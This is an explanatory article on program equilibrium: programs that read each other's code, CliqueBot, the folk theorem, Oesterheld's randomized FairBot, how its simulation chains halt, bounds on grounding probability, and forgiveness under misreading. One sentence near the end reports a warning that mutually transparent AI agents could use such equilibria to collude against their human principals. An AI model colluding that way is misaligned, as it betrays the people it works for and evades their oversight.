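# Randomized punishment between programs that can read each other's source code

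## Background: games played by programs that read each other's code

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. In a program game, each player writes a computer program that reads the source code of the other players' programs and then chooses a move. A program can punish its opponent for what the opponent's code would do, so two strangers can hold each other to cooperation without a court, even if they meet only once. Some programs also use random numbers, which keep them from running one another forever and let them retaliate with a probability their author has chosen.

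### The giving game

In game theory, a game has a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player, which assigns a number (the payoff) to every combination of actions. A player may choose one action outright (a pure strategy) or choose randomly among several with fixed probabilities (a mixed strategy). A combination of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no player can raise their expected payoff by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

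Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described a small example to Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview. Each of two players either gives the other player 3 (cooperates) or takes 1 for themselves (defects), and neither cares what the other ends up with. The payoffs of this giving game, player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
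|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting gives player 1 1 more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each player then gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Games with this structure are called Prisoner's Dilemmas, and "one-shot" means that the players play only once.

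The structure appears in less artificial settings. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds, each with $10,000 left to give away. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent cleaning its own town's streets at 3. Assuming that neither cares about the other town's streets, each gets 40,000 units if both pay for climate work and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. If only one pays for climate work, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000.

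The textbook remedy is repetition. Players who expect to keep meeting can each cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. This is an equilibrium if they care enough about the future. The two funds cannot use this remedy because they are spending their last money.

### Submitting a program instead of a move

In a program game based on the giving game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other program's source code and outputs an action, and the players collect the payoffs that the giving game, called the base game, assigns to those two actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one.

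The best-known program for this setting is CliqueBot:

```
if opponent's code = my code:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    defect
```

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot. The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects. Player 1 then earns 1 by defecting, 0 by cooperating and something in between by randomizing. All of these are worse than 3, and the same goes for player 2, so neither player gains by deviating.

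The dominance argument is still correct about the base game, where it compares player 1's two actions while holding player 2's action fixed. But in the program game, player 1 cannot change what their program does without changing its code, which changes what player 2's program does. Cooperation is possible in the program game but not guaranteed, because two programs that defect whatever they read are also in equilibrium. The most anyone can earn against such a program is 1.

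Several people found this program independently. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard, 1988) called it MIRROR. Just before the paper went to print, Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Howard's idea that players might recognize each other's types came from the economist K. G. Binmore, who had suggested studying players with their code numbers written on their foreheads. *Computability Restraints* (Rubinstein, 1998) analysed a "machine game" of the same kind. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced the term "program equilibrium". It was motivated by software agents that act for people on the internet, and it built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

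Howard also imagined a tournament in which five copies of MIRROR and five unconditional defectors each play everyone else once. Each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. A defector scores 9 points and a MIRROR scores 13, because MIRROR defects against the defectors but cooperates with the other copies of itself.

Rubinstein points out that a program cannot recognize itself just by comparing its input with a stored copy of itself, because the whole program is necessarily longer than any text it contains. Howard solved this by writing a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the opponent's text begins with the quoted passage and that the rest is that passage again, in quotation marks. He printed a working version in 37 lines of BASIC. Later authors usually skip this construction. For example, *Characterising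 Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) assumes that every program can read its own code.

### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

When CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it, it is carrying out a punishment, an action that a program takes because it found that the opponent's program deviates, and which makes the deviation unprofitable. How much the same device can achieve in other games depends on how severe a punishment the game allows. The measure of this is the minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the other players can hold a player to when that player responds as well as possible. For player *i* it is

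*vᵢ* = min over *s₋ᵢ* of max over *aᵢ* of *uᵢ*(*aᵢ*, *s₋ᵢ*),

where *uᵢ* is player *i*'s utility function, *aᵢ* ranges over player *i*'s actions and *s₋ᵢ* over the strategies of all the others, who randomize independently of one another. In the giving game the worst a player can do to the other is to withhold the 3. The other then does best by taking 1, so each player's minimax payoff is 1.

A list of payoffs, one for each player, is feasible if some combination of the players' strategies produces it, and individually rational if it gives every player at least their minimax payoff. Tennenholtz proved that the payoffs of the program equilibria of a game are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones. Game theorists first knew such results, called folk theorems, from repeated games, where players punish a deviation in later rounds, whereas programs that read each other's code can punish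 it in the same encounter.

The proof generalizes CliqueBot. All players submit the same program, which lists the strategy each player follows in the target outcome and, for every player *i*, the strategies the others can use to hold *i* down to the minimax payoff. When the program runs, it looks up which player it is acting for and compares the text of the others' programs with its own. If player *i*'s program differs, it plays its part in punishing *i*. If they all match, it plays its part in the target outcome. A player who deviates alone therefore gets at most the minimax payoff, which is no more than the target payoff. The converse also has a short proof when there are two players. A player can always submit a program that ignores its input and plays the mixed strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, that guarantee equals the minimax payoff, so no equilibrium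 can give the player less.

The theorem supports many outcomes, including uneven ones. Suppose the target in the giving game is that player 1 always cooperates while player 2 cooperates only half the time. Player 1 then expects 1.5 and player 2 expects 3.5. Player 1 still does better than the 1 it would get under punishment, so the threat of punishment is enough to keep it cooperating. The theorem gives no reason to expect this outcome rather than the even one. Conitzer and Oesterheld raise the same difficulty about repeated games, where players face a vast number of equilibria and need some way to select among them.

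In some games the harshest punishment is random. In one such game, one player wins by matching the other's choice of heads or tails, and the other wins by avoiding the match. An opponent who knows which side the punisher will choose can always win, so the punisher can hold the opponent to even odds only by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Tennenholtz's programs can do this because they output a probability for each action.

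### An extra space

All of this depends on comparing the programs' texts. If player 1 submits CliqueBot and player 2 means to do the same but types one extra space, the comparison fails on both sides, both programs defect, and each player gets 1 instead of 3. Oesterheld's example in the interview is the program "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". CliqueBot defects against it, although it expresses the same rule in another order. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" for this reason.

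Howard expected from the start that a population of self-recognizing programs would split into types that cooperate internally and defect against each other over tiny differences, which he called "scarcely unknown in the real world". He suggested comparing only the subroutine that handles the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that programs could differ in everything else. He also suggested a pair of programs that recognize each other though neither recognizes itself. Both ideas help, but the programmers still have to agree beforehand on some exact piece of text. That may be easy for two people who can talk first, but it is much harder for people who write their programs at different times and never speak, or for the two charitable funds, whose software would contain code specific to each fund's causes.

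### Two programs that wait for each other

The natural fix is to make the program respond to what the opponent's program does, regardless of how the code is written. The simplest way is to run the opponent's program. For example, a program can run the opponent's program, give it its own code as the opponent to face, and copy the result. This program defects against one that always defects and cooperates with one that always cooperates, and extra spaces in the opponent's code make no difference.

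If both players submit this program, A begins by running B on A's code, that run of B begins by running A on B's code, and so on, so no run ever returns an answer. Rubinstein attributes this to the rule itself, because "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C" is not an algorithm and does not determine a single action when both players follow it. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the rule.

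A theory of program games has to specify what happens when programs never halt. The programs in Tennenholtz's language contain no loops, so they always halt. Rubinstein assigns each player a default action, which applies if their machine never produces a legitimate output. If that default were defection in the giving game, each player would get 1 when the two copying programs met. Cooper and colleagues leave the payoffs undefined when programs fail to halt, and concentrate on programs that always halt.

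Howard considered a program with a time limit, which simulates its opponent for *N* steps, copies the opponent's move if the simulation finishes, and defects otherwise. This works against an opponent that decides quickly. But when two such programs with the same *N* meet, each needs more than *N* steps to simulate the other, so both defect. Making cooperation the default would be worse, since an opponent could run past the limit, defect, and get a payoff of 4. With unequal limits, the program with the larger *N* can predict the other. Howard describes the resulting hierarchy, in which every program has another above it that can predict its moves.

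### What the random numbers are for

Randomization deals with the regress differently. If every simulating program has a small chance of acting at once, without simulating anyone, a chain of simulations may grow long but it ends with probability 1. The ε-grounded FairBot of Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, works this way: it cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise copies what the opponent does against it. (Programs that search for a formal proof about the opponent's behaviour escape the regress by another route.)

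Random numbers also let a program fit the strength of its punishment to the offence. In the giving game, a player who defects gains 1. If the opponent's program responds by withholding its gift with probability *r*, the defector loses 3*r* on average. Any *r* above one third therefore makes defecting a loss, and retaliating every time punishes the defector about three times as much as deterrence requires.

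Cooper and colleagues suggest that the submitted programs could stand for AI agents whose code other agents can inspect, smart contracts (programs that carry out an agreement automatically), the prompts that people give to language models, or institutions that publish the rules they follow. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that publishes the source code of the AI system that decides its donations. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* treats contracts and price-matching promises as conditional commitments and connects them with program equilibrium.

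These models assume that every program receives the others' complete code, that the disclosed code is the code that will run, and that the action it outputs takes effect. They do not cover developers who publish one program and run another, or who publish nothing. Conitzer and Oesterheld add that the rational players in a program game are the people who submit the programs, so the theory leaves open how an AI agent should reason when it can read its opponent's code. Levine warns that mutually transparent agents could use the same equilibria to collude against their human principals.

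## Writing a program that retaliates and still halts

A program that simply runs its opponent and copies the result never returns an answer when it meets its own copy. Oesterheld repaired this by putting one instruction in front, which gives the ε-grounded FairBot:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this program
    copy its action
```

The programmer chooses ε, a small probability such as 0.05. Grounding means acting on the first instruction without simulating anyone. The FairBot defects only if a run of the opponent's program against it ended in defection.

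### One run between two copies

Suppose both players submit the FairBot with ε = 0.05. Call player 1's program A and player 2's program B. Each time either program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and it grounds if the number is below 0.05. One run of A might go like this:

1. A draws 0.62, so it runs B on A's code.
2. That run of B draws 0.31, so it runs A on B's code.
3. That run of A draws 0.03, so it cooperates outright.
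4. The run of B copies this and cooperates, and the original run of A copies B and cooperates.

The game also runs B for player 2. This separate run uses fresh random numbers, so its chain may have a different length. For example, B might draw 0.02 and cooperate without running A. The last run in every chain cooperates, and each earlier run copies the action of the next. Both players therefore cooperate with certainty, however long the two chains are.

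A player might hope to submit a program that cooperates when the FairBot simulates it and defects when its move counts. The model leaves no room for this. In the real game, player 2's program receives player 1's code, and in the simulation it receives exactly the same thing. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, makes this precise by treating the random numbers as an input too. Each program is deterministic but receives an endless string of random bits. With ε = 1/16, for example, the FairBot cooperates outright if its first four bits are all 0. A simulated run and a real run of the same program can then differ only because their bits differ. (A real computer might leak the difference in other ways, for instance through a clock.)

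### How long the chain gets

Each run starts another with probability 1 − ε, so a chain contains at least *k* nested simulations with probability (1 − ε)^*k*. This probability shrinks towards 0 as *k* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of nested simulations is the sum of these probabilities over all *k* from 1 upwards, which is

(1 − ε)/ε.

That makes 19 simulations on average at ε = 0.05 and 99 at ε = 0.01. Some chains are much longer. About one run in a hundred contains 90 or more nested simulations at ε = 0.05, and about 460 or more at ε = 0.01. Every run except the innermost waits for the next one to return, so the computer must hold all of them in memory. Long chains can also take too much time. A tournament that Filan took part in disqualified any program that ran too long.

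Only one of the two programs needs a chance of grounding. A program that always copies, which is a FairBot with ε = 0, halts against a FairBot with a positive ε because every second run in the chain has a chance to ground. Oesterheld therefore states the equilibrium result for two FairBots with different values of ε, where at least one value is above 0 and neither is above 2/3.

Besides ending the chain, ε settles which action the two copies arrive at. This is easiest to see in an earlier program, NicerBot, which has no chain. NicerBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise cooperates with the same probability as its opponent. It learns that probability from a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. If two copies of NicerBot meet and each cooperates with probability *p*, then

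*p* = ε + (1 − ε)*p*,

and the only solution for a positive ε is *p* = 1. With ε = 0 the equation says only that *p* = *p*, which is Rubinstein's difficulty with "I play C if and only if my opponent plays C". If the first instruction were "defect" instead, the equation would become *p* = (1 − ε)*p*, and two copies would always defect. The same holds for the FairBot, where the instruction "cooperate" is the only place from which cooperation can enter a chain of copies.

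### How large ε can be

A larger ε makes the chains shorter, but it also makes the FairBot cooperate more often with opponents that defect. Above some value of ε, an opponent does better by defecting against the FairBot than by cooperating.

To find that value, suppose player 2 deviates by submitting some other program, which defects with probability *q* when it faces the FairBot. When the FairBot simulates this program, it runs the same code on the same input, so the simulated run also defects with probability *q*. The FairBot defects only if it simulates and the simulated run defects, which happens with probability (1 − ε)*q*. In the giving game, player 2 gains 1 whenever it defects and loses 3 whenever the FairBot does. Its expected payoff is therefore

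3 + *q* − 3(1 − ε)*q*.

Deviating does not raise a program's expected payoff if 3(1 − ε) is at least 1, which means that ε must be at most 2/3. This is the source of the 2/3 in Oesterheld's result. The limit does not depend on *q*, so it is the same for a program that always defects and for one that defects once in a thousand runs. At ε = 0.05, a program that always defects has an expected payoff of 1.15, compared with 3 if it cooperated.

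In most Prisoner's Dilemmas *q* does not drop out. The giving game is unusual because defecting is worth exactly 1 whatever the other player does. Consider the payoffs that textbooks often use:

| Deviator's payoff | FairBot cooperates | FairBot defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Deviator cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Deviator defects** | 5 | 1 |

The deviator's real move and the FairBot's move come from separate runs with separate random numbers, so they are independent. Writing *p* for (1 − ε)*q*, the probability that the FairBot defects, the deviator expects

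3(1 − *q*)(1 − *p*) + 5*q*(1 − *p*) + *qp* = 3 + *q*[2 − (1 − ε)(3 + *q*)].

The deviation increases the deviator's payoff if the bracket is positive. For a program that always defects, *q* is 1 and the bracket is 2 − 4(1 − ε), so any ε up to 1/2 deters it. For a program that defects very rarely, *q* is close to 0 and the bracket is close to 2 − 3(1 − ε), so only an ε up to 1/3 deters it. The limits for other programs fall between these two, so ε must be at most 1/3 to deter all of them.

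The rare defector is harder to deter because it loses less from retaliation. When the FairBot defects instead of cooperating, a defecting player's payoff falls by 4, from 5 to 1, while a cooperating player's falls by 3, from 3 to 0. An unconditional defector therefore always loses 4. A rare defector usually loses 3, because a different run triggered the retaliation and it is usually cooperating in the real one. Either defector gains 2 from each defection against a FairBot that cooperates.

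If ε = 0.4, an unconditional defector's expected payoff is 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 it would get by always cooperating. But a program that defects one time in six has an expected payoff of about 3.017, and any defection frequency between zero and one in three yields some gain. Even this small gain breaks the equilibrium, and a programmer who tested the FairBot only against an unconditional defector would miss it.

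The same calculation works for any Prisoner's Dilemma. Let *T* be the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff for mutual defection and *S* the payoff for cooperating against a defector. The bracket changes at a constant rate as *q* rises, so it is enough to check the two extremes. Two conditions result:

- ε ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*), which deters the rare defector;
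- ε ≤ 1 − (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which deters the unconditional defector.

With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the unconditional defector is harder to deter and limits ε to 1/2, whereas the rare defector would allow 2/3. With payoffs of 7, 3, 1 and 0, no ε works. A rare defector then gains 4 each time it defects and loses at most 3 from retaliation, so even a FairBot that almost never grounds cannot deter it.

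### Tit for tat in a single encounter

Oesterheld compares the FairBot to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost run of a chain corresponds to the first round, because the program acts there without having seen a move by its opponent. Each run further out corresponds to the next round, and the real move corresponds to the last. Since every run grounds with probability ε, the number of rounds is random, as in a repeated game that stops after each round with probability ε.

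The same limits on ε appear in the repeated game. Suppose a player with the textbook payoffs defects once against tit for tat and then cooperates. The player gains 2 in that round and loses 3 in the next, which takes place with probability 1 − ε, so defecting once brings no net gain if ε is at most 1/3. A player who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + (1 − ε)/ε. Always cooperating brings 3/ε, which equals that total at ε = 1/2. The limit of 1/3 therefore comes from a single defection here and from a rare defector in the program game, while the limit of 1/2 comes from an unconditional defector in both.

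If the players in a repeated game know which round is the last, they gain by defecting in it, because no later round remains in which to punish them. The FairBot's real move always comes in the last round, but the opponent's program cannot exploit this because it receives the same input in every round.

Because of this correspondence, a program inherits properties of the strategy it copies, including exploitability, which measures how much more the opponent can end up with than the player using the strategy. Tit for tat is slightly exploitable. In the giving game, an unconditional defector gets 4 against its 0 in the first round, and from then on both get 1. Matches last 1/ε rounds on average, so the difference of 4 comes to 4ε per round. The difference is also 4ε for the FairBot, which cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε and so expects 1 − ε, while the defector expects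 1 + 3ε. A program that defects with probability *q* ends up 4ε*q* ahead of the FairBot, so no opponent can get more than 4ε ahead. Oesterheld told Filan that, in general, a program built from a repeated-game strategy is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

For the programmer, this turns the choice of ε into a trade between exploitability and run time. In the giving game the figures are:

| ε | Average nested simulations between two copies | Payoff of an unconditional defector | Payoff of the FairBot it meets |
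|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

All four values deter defection. Lowering the value from 0.05 to 0.01 saves the FairBot 0.04 against a defector but makes its chains about five times as long, which hardly seems worth it unless defectors are common or computation is nearly free.

### Other reactions than copying

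Copying is only one way to react to a simulated action. Oesterheld generalized the FairBot to the ε-grounded πBot, where π is a policy with two parts. It says what to play when grounding, and it says how to react to each action the opponent might take in the simulation:

```
with probability ε:
    play what π says when nothing has been seen
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this program
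    call the resulting action a
    play what π says in reply to a
```

The FairBot is the πBot whose policy is "start by cooperating, then copy". A policy's reply can be random, so a program can punish with a probability below 1. The base game can be any two-player game, and if it has more than two actions, the policy can do more than reward and punish. Oesterheld mentioned to Filan policies that reply a little more cooperatively than the opponent acted, in the hope of gradually reaching a good outcome.

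For instance, suppose each player has $3 and can give the other any whole number of dollars, keeping the rest. A policy might give nothing when it doesn't simulate its opponent, and otherwise give one dollar more than the simulated opponent did, up to $3. When two copies meet, the innermost run gives $0, the next gives $1, and so on outwards, so the real move is to give $3 whenever the chain contains at least three nested simulations. At ε = 0.05, this happens about 86 percent of the time. An opponent that never gives anything receives at most $1, but one that always gives $2 usually receives $3, so opponents can exploit this policy by giving a dollar less than it does.

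Suppose two πBots with different policies meet, both with ε = 0.05. Player 1 submits the FairBot, and player 2 submits a program that copies in the same way but defects when it grounds. Every chain ends when player 1's program grounds and cooperates or player 2's grounds and defects, and the runs above copy that action. Player 1's program cooperates about 51 percent of the time and player 2's about 49 percent. In the giving game each player expects about 2, which for player 2 is about 1 less than if both had submitted the FairBot.

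A πBot's policy must be what Cooper and colleagues call myopic, meaning that it can depend only on the opponent's last action in the simulated match. This rules out some of the best-known strategies for repeated games. "Win-stay, lose-switch" repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it depends on both players' last moves. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, depends on the whole history of the match.

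### Why not run two simulations?

A program can learn more by running more simulations. To play "win-stay, lose-switch", it could run the opponent's program to learn the opponent's last move and run itself to learn its own. It could also run the opponent's program several times to better estimate how often it defects. Neither approach causes problems against an opponent that simulates nobody. But when the opponent is built the same way, each run starts at least two more, and the chain of simulations becomes a tree.

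With two simulations per run, the first level of the tree contains 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, the second 4(1 − ε)², and so on. At ε = 0.05 each level is 1.9 times as large as the one before, and the tenth level contains about 600 runs on average. Some branches end by grounding, but new ones appear faster. Cooper and colleagues calculate the chance that the whole tree ever ends. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability that the tree is at most *t* levels deep. A tree with no levels requires the first run to ground, so *f*(0) = ε. For a deeper tree, either the first run grounds or both of its subtrees must be at most *t* − 1 levels deep:

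*f*(*t*) = ε + (1 − ε) *f*(*t* − 1)².

For ε below 1/2, *f*(0) is smaller than ε/(1 − ε). And if *f*(*t* − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), the equation gives

*f*(*t*) ≤ ε + ε²/(1 − ε) = ε/(1 − ε),

so the bound holds at every depth. The program halts with probability at most ε/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.05 this is about 5 percent, and at ε = 0.01 it is about 1 percent. Nearly all the runs that do halt are ones in which the program grounds at once and learns nothing about its opponent. A small ε, which protects a program with one simulation from exploitation, makes a program with two simulations almost certain to run forever.

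Raising ε does not help much. At 1/2 the tree ends with probability 1, but its average size is still infinite. At 0.6 the average falls to four simulations, but the program acts blindly more than half the time. An unconditional defector's expected payoff against it in the giving game would be 2.8, nearly the 3 that mutual cooperation brings.

Cooper and colleagues prove a more general version in which the number of simulations per run may be random. If a program starts more than one simulation on average, counting the runs in which it grounds and starts none, it has a positive probability of never halting against its copy. At an average of exactly one, the expected run time is already infinite. A πBot with ε = 0.05 starts 0.95 simulations on average, so it could add a second simulation to at most about one in twenty of its simulating runs. For the same reason, the πBot copes badly with more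 than one opponent, though Cooper and colleagues found a way around the limit of one simulation on average by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive.

### Is the back-and-forth a waste?

Even with a single simulation per run, most of the computation seems pointless, because two FairBots with ε = 0.01 make about a hundred nested calls on average to reach a "cooperate" that was certain from the start. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post with a short Python version of the program, lists long run times among its problems. Filan made a similar complaint to Oesterheld, saying that a program searching for a proof that its opponent will cooperate needs a fixed amount of time against a copy of itself, whereas the FairBot takes longer the smaller its ε is.

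Oesterheld agreed that this was basically right, but replied that the programs don't have to be run naively. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, often rewrite code into a faster equivalent. A compiler that recognized two πBots could skip the nested calls and draw the depth of the chain directly from the geometric distribution (the distribution of the number of runs before one grounds), which takes one step however deep the chain is. It would then take the grounding action of whichever program comes last in the chain and apply the two players' policies to it in turn, from the inside out. For two FairBots, the compiler can replace the whole procedure with "cooperate", because the innermost action is always "cooperate" and every policy after it is "copy".

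In the three-dollar example, a compiler that drew a depth of seven would start from $0, add a dollar at each of the next three steps, and stop at $3, without running either program. The shortcut changes only the speed, because the move has the same probabilities as it would if the programs had run each other. A player who uses it can therefore still play against one who does not.

The shortcut depends on recognizing the opponent's program. Oesterheld was proposing only the sort of specific optimization that compilers already make, not a general search for proofs. Filan suggested that the program itself could do something similar, first checking whether the opponent's code matches its own or a known variant, cooperating if it does, and simulating only otherwise. An extra space would defeat this check, as it defeats CliqueBot's, but the program would then simulate the opponent and still cooperate,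 only more slowly.

If no compiler recognizes the opponent, the FairBot has to run the opponent's code. If the opponent simulates nobody, the FairBot runs it at most once, and there is no chain to shorten. Long chains arise only against programs that run the FairBot in return. Many of those are likely to be FairBots or close variants, which a compiler is most likely to recognize.

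## Setting the probability of punishment when the opponent also randomizes

The FairBot retaliates whenever its simulation of the opponent ends in defection, although in the giving game about a third as much retaliation would deter. A programmer can lower the rate by adding a retaliation probability *r*:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's program against this program
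    if it cooperated, cooperate
    if it defected, defect with probability r, else cooperate
```

Against an opponent that defects with probability *q*, this program defects with probability (1 − ε)*rq*, so *r*(1 − ε) replaces 1 − ε in the conditions for deterrence. In the giving game, *r*(1 − ε) must be at least 1/3, so *r* must be at least about 0.35 when ε = 0.05. With the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, *r*(1 − ε) must be at least 2/3, so *r* must be at least about 0.70 for the same ε.

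Since only the product (1 − ε)*r* matters, the program can draw the random number for *r* before it simulates. At ε = 0.05 and *r* = 0.4, it would cooperate 62 percent of the time whatever the simulation returned, so in those cases it can skip the simulation. The program is then a plain FairBot with ε = 0.62, and two copies start about 0.6 nested simulations on average instead of 19. A separate *r* is useful only if the reaction should depend on what the opponent did, for example if the program should always punish a large theft but seldom a small one.

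If programs never made mistakes, there would be little reason to set *r* below 1, apart from the shorter run time. Two copies cooperate with certainty at any *r*, and a lower *r* makes the program cooperate more often with defectors. With ε = 0.05, its expected payoff against an unconditional defector falls from 0.95 at *r* = 1 to 0.38 at *r* = 0.4.

### How one misreading spreads

The calculations so far assume that a program reads the result of a simulation correctly. This is reasonable if the simulated program returns a single bit, but less so for the language-model prompts that Cooper and colleagues mention, because the simulated model may answer with a paragraph that the simulating program has to classify.

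Suppose each program misreads a simulated action with probability δ, in either direction. Let *d* be the probability that a run defects when two copies meet. The run that it simulates also defects with probability *d*, since both players submitted the same program. The simulating program takes the result for a defection if the simulated run defected and it read this correctly, which has probability (1 − δ)*d*, or if the simulated run cooperated and it misread this, which has probability δ(1 − *d*). The two add up to δ + (1 − 2δ)*d*. The program defects only if it also simulates and retaliates, so

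*d* = (1 − ε)*r*[δ + (1 − 2δ)*d*],

which gives

*d* = (1 − ε)*r*δ / [1 − (1 − ε)*r*(1 − 2δ)].

With *r* = 1 and an error rate of 1 percent, two copies defect about 14 percent of the time at ε = 0.05 and about 33 percent at ε = 0.01. The numerator is the chance that a run defects because of its own misreading, which is just under 1 percent in both cases. Dividing by the bracket adds the defections copied from deeper runs. If one run deep in a chain mistakes cooperation for defection, it defects, the run above copies it, and so on up to the real move, unless a run along the way mistakes defection for cooperation. Chains tend to be longer at the smaller ε, so they contain more readings that can go wrong.

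For small ε and δ, and *r* = 1, the formula is close to δ/(ε + 2δ). Errors do little harm if they are much rarer than grounding. But if ε shrinks towards 0 while δ stays fixed, *d* approaches one half, however small δ is. The last section's advice to make ε small to protect the program from defectors therefore has a limit, which depends on how reliably the program reads its simulations.

Errors that only turn cooperation into defection are worse than errors in both directions. Suppose the program counts a crashed simulation as a defection and 1 percent of simulations crash. Only grounding then turns a defection back into cooperation, and two copies defect about 16 percent of the time at ε = 0.05 and about 50 percent at ε = 0.01. Counting crashes as cooperation would avoid this but would reward opponents for crashing on purpose.

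### Forgiveness as the remedy

Tit for tat has the same weakness in the repeated game. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that its performance deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise, and that some unconditional generosity repairs this without exposing the player to exploitation. Since, as Oesterheld proved, programs inherit properties of the repeated-game strategies they copy, one would expect generosity to help here too. With an error rate of 1 percent in the giving game, the formula gives:

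| ε | *r* | How often two copies defect | Payoff of each copy | Payoff of an unconditional defector | Payoff of the program it meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 33% | 2.34 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 14% | 2.72 | 1.18 | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 0.7 | 1.9% | 2.96 | 2.02 | 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6% | 2.99 | 2.87 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 2.99 | 3.15 | 0.28 |

At *r* = 0.4 the echo is nearly gone and deterrence still holds, though barely. Misreading weakens deterrence slightly, because the program now responds to a change in the opponent's behaviour with strength (1 − ε)*r*(1 − 2δ), which must be at least 1/3 for deterrence to hold. This raises the minimum *r* from 0.35 to about 0.36. At *r* = 0.3 an unconditional defector gets 3.15, more than the 2.99 it could get by always cooperating.

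Molander's claim about exploitation holds here in the sense that an opponent can't raise its own payoff by defecting against the program with *r* = 0.4. But it can finish about 2.5 ahead of the program, compared with about 0.2 at *r* = 1. Whether this matters depends on whom the program meets. If ε = 0.05 and every opponent either always defects or is a copy of the program, retaliating every time earns more than *r* = 0.4 only when nearly a third or more of the opponents are defectors.

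Errors also mean that two copies of the program with *r* = 1 are no longer in equilibrium. An opponent that always cooperates gets 2.97 against the program, while a copy gets only 2.72, because the copy retaliates against misreadings and sets off further retaliation. A player facing this program therefore does better by never retaliating, but then the other player does better by defecting. At the lowest value of *r* that deters defection, about 0.36, an opponent gets the same 2.99 whatever it does, and two copies are in equilibrium again. At *r* = 0.4 two copies are not quite in equilibrium, but a player gains less than 0.001 by switching to unconditional cooperation. That seems acceptable, since this value gives the opponent a definite reason not to defect.

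A forum post, *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, objects that NicerBot is not a best response to itself either. Without errors, the objection is wrong for players choosing which program to submit, because no program gets more than 3 against NicerBot in the giving game when ε is at most 2/3. The objection does apply to an agent that takes its opponent's probability of cooperating as fixed, because such an agent always gains 1 by defecting.

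Biologists call the forgiving version generous tit for tat. Frozen Evolution, a website on evolutionary biology, attributes it to Nowak and Sigmund (1992) and gives its probability of forgiving a defection as 30 percent. The program game with the textbook payoffs gives almost the same number. At ε = 0.05, *r* must be at least 0.70, so the program can forgive at most 30 percent of defections. In the giving game it can forgive nearly two thirds, so a programmer shouldn't copy a forgiveness rate from one game to another.

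Echoes can also be useful. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma that Cooper and colleagues analyse, each player who cooperates gives 1 to everyone, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2 instead. Every program simulates one randomly chosen opponent and copies it. If player 1 defects with probability *q*, each of the others defects with some probability *p*, where

*p* = ½(1 − ε)*q* + ½(1 − ε)*p*.

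The first term covers the runs that simulate player 1, and the second covers those that simulate the third player, who may be defecting in response to player 1. Solving gives *p* = *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), or about 0.9*q* at ε = 0.05. Player 1 gains *q* and loses 2*p*, so defecting leaves it worse off. If the programs reacted only to player 1's own defections, *p* would be 0.475*q* and player 1 would gain slightly by defecting. Deterrence therefore depends on the programs also reacting to the third player's defections, which leaves less room for forgiveness. If the programs retaliated only with probability *r*, *r* would have to be at least 0.70 to deter defection in this game.

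### An opponent that cooperates 95 percent of the time

Some opponents defect rarely, either on purpose or because their programmers could not get the rate down to zero. Oesterheld told Filan it was unclear whether a program should always defect against someone who cooperates 95 percent of the time. If someone defects 5 percent more, he asked, "how much should you punish me for that?" He thought the answer probably depends a lot on the game, and gave this as a reason why papers on program equilibrium don't formalize the question.

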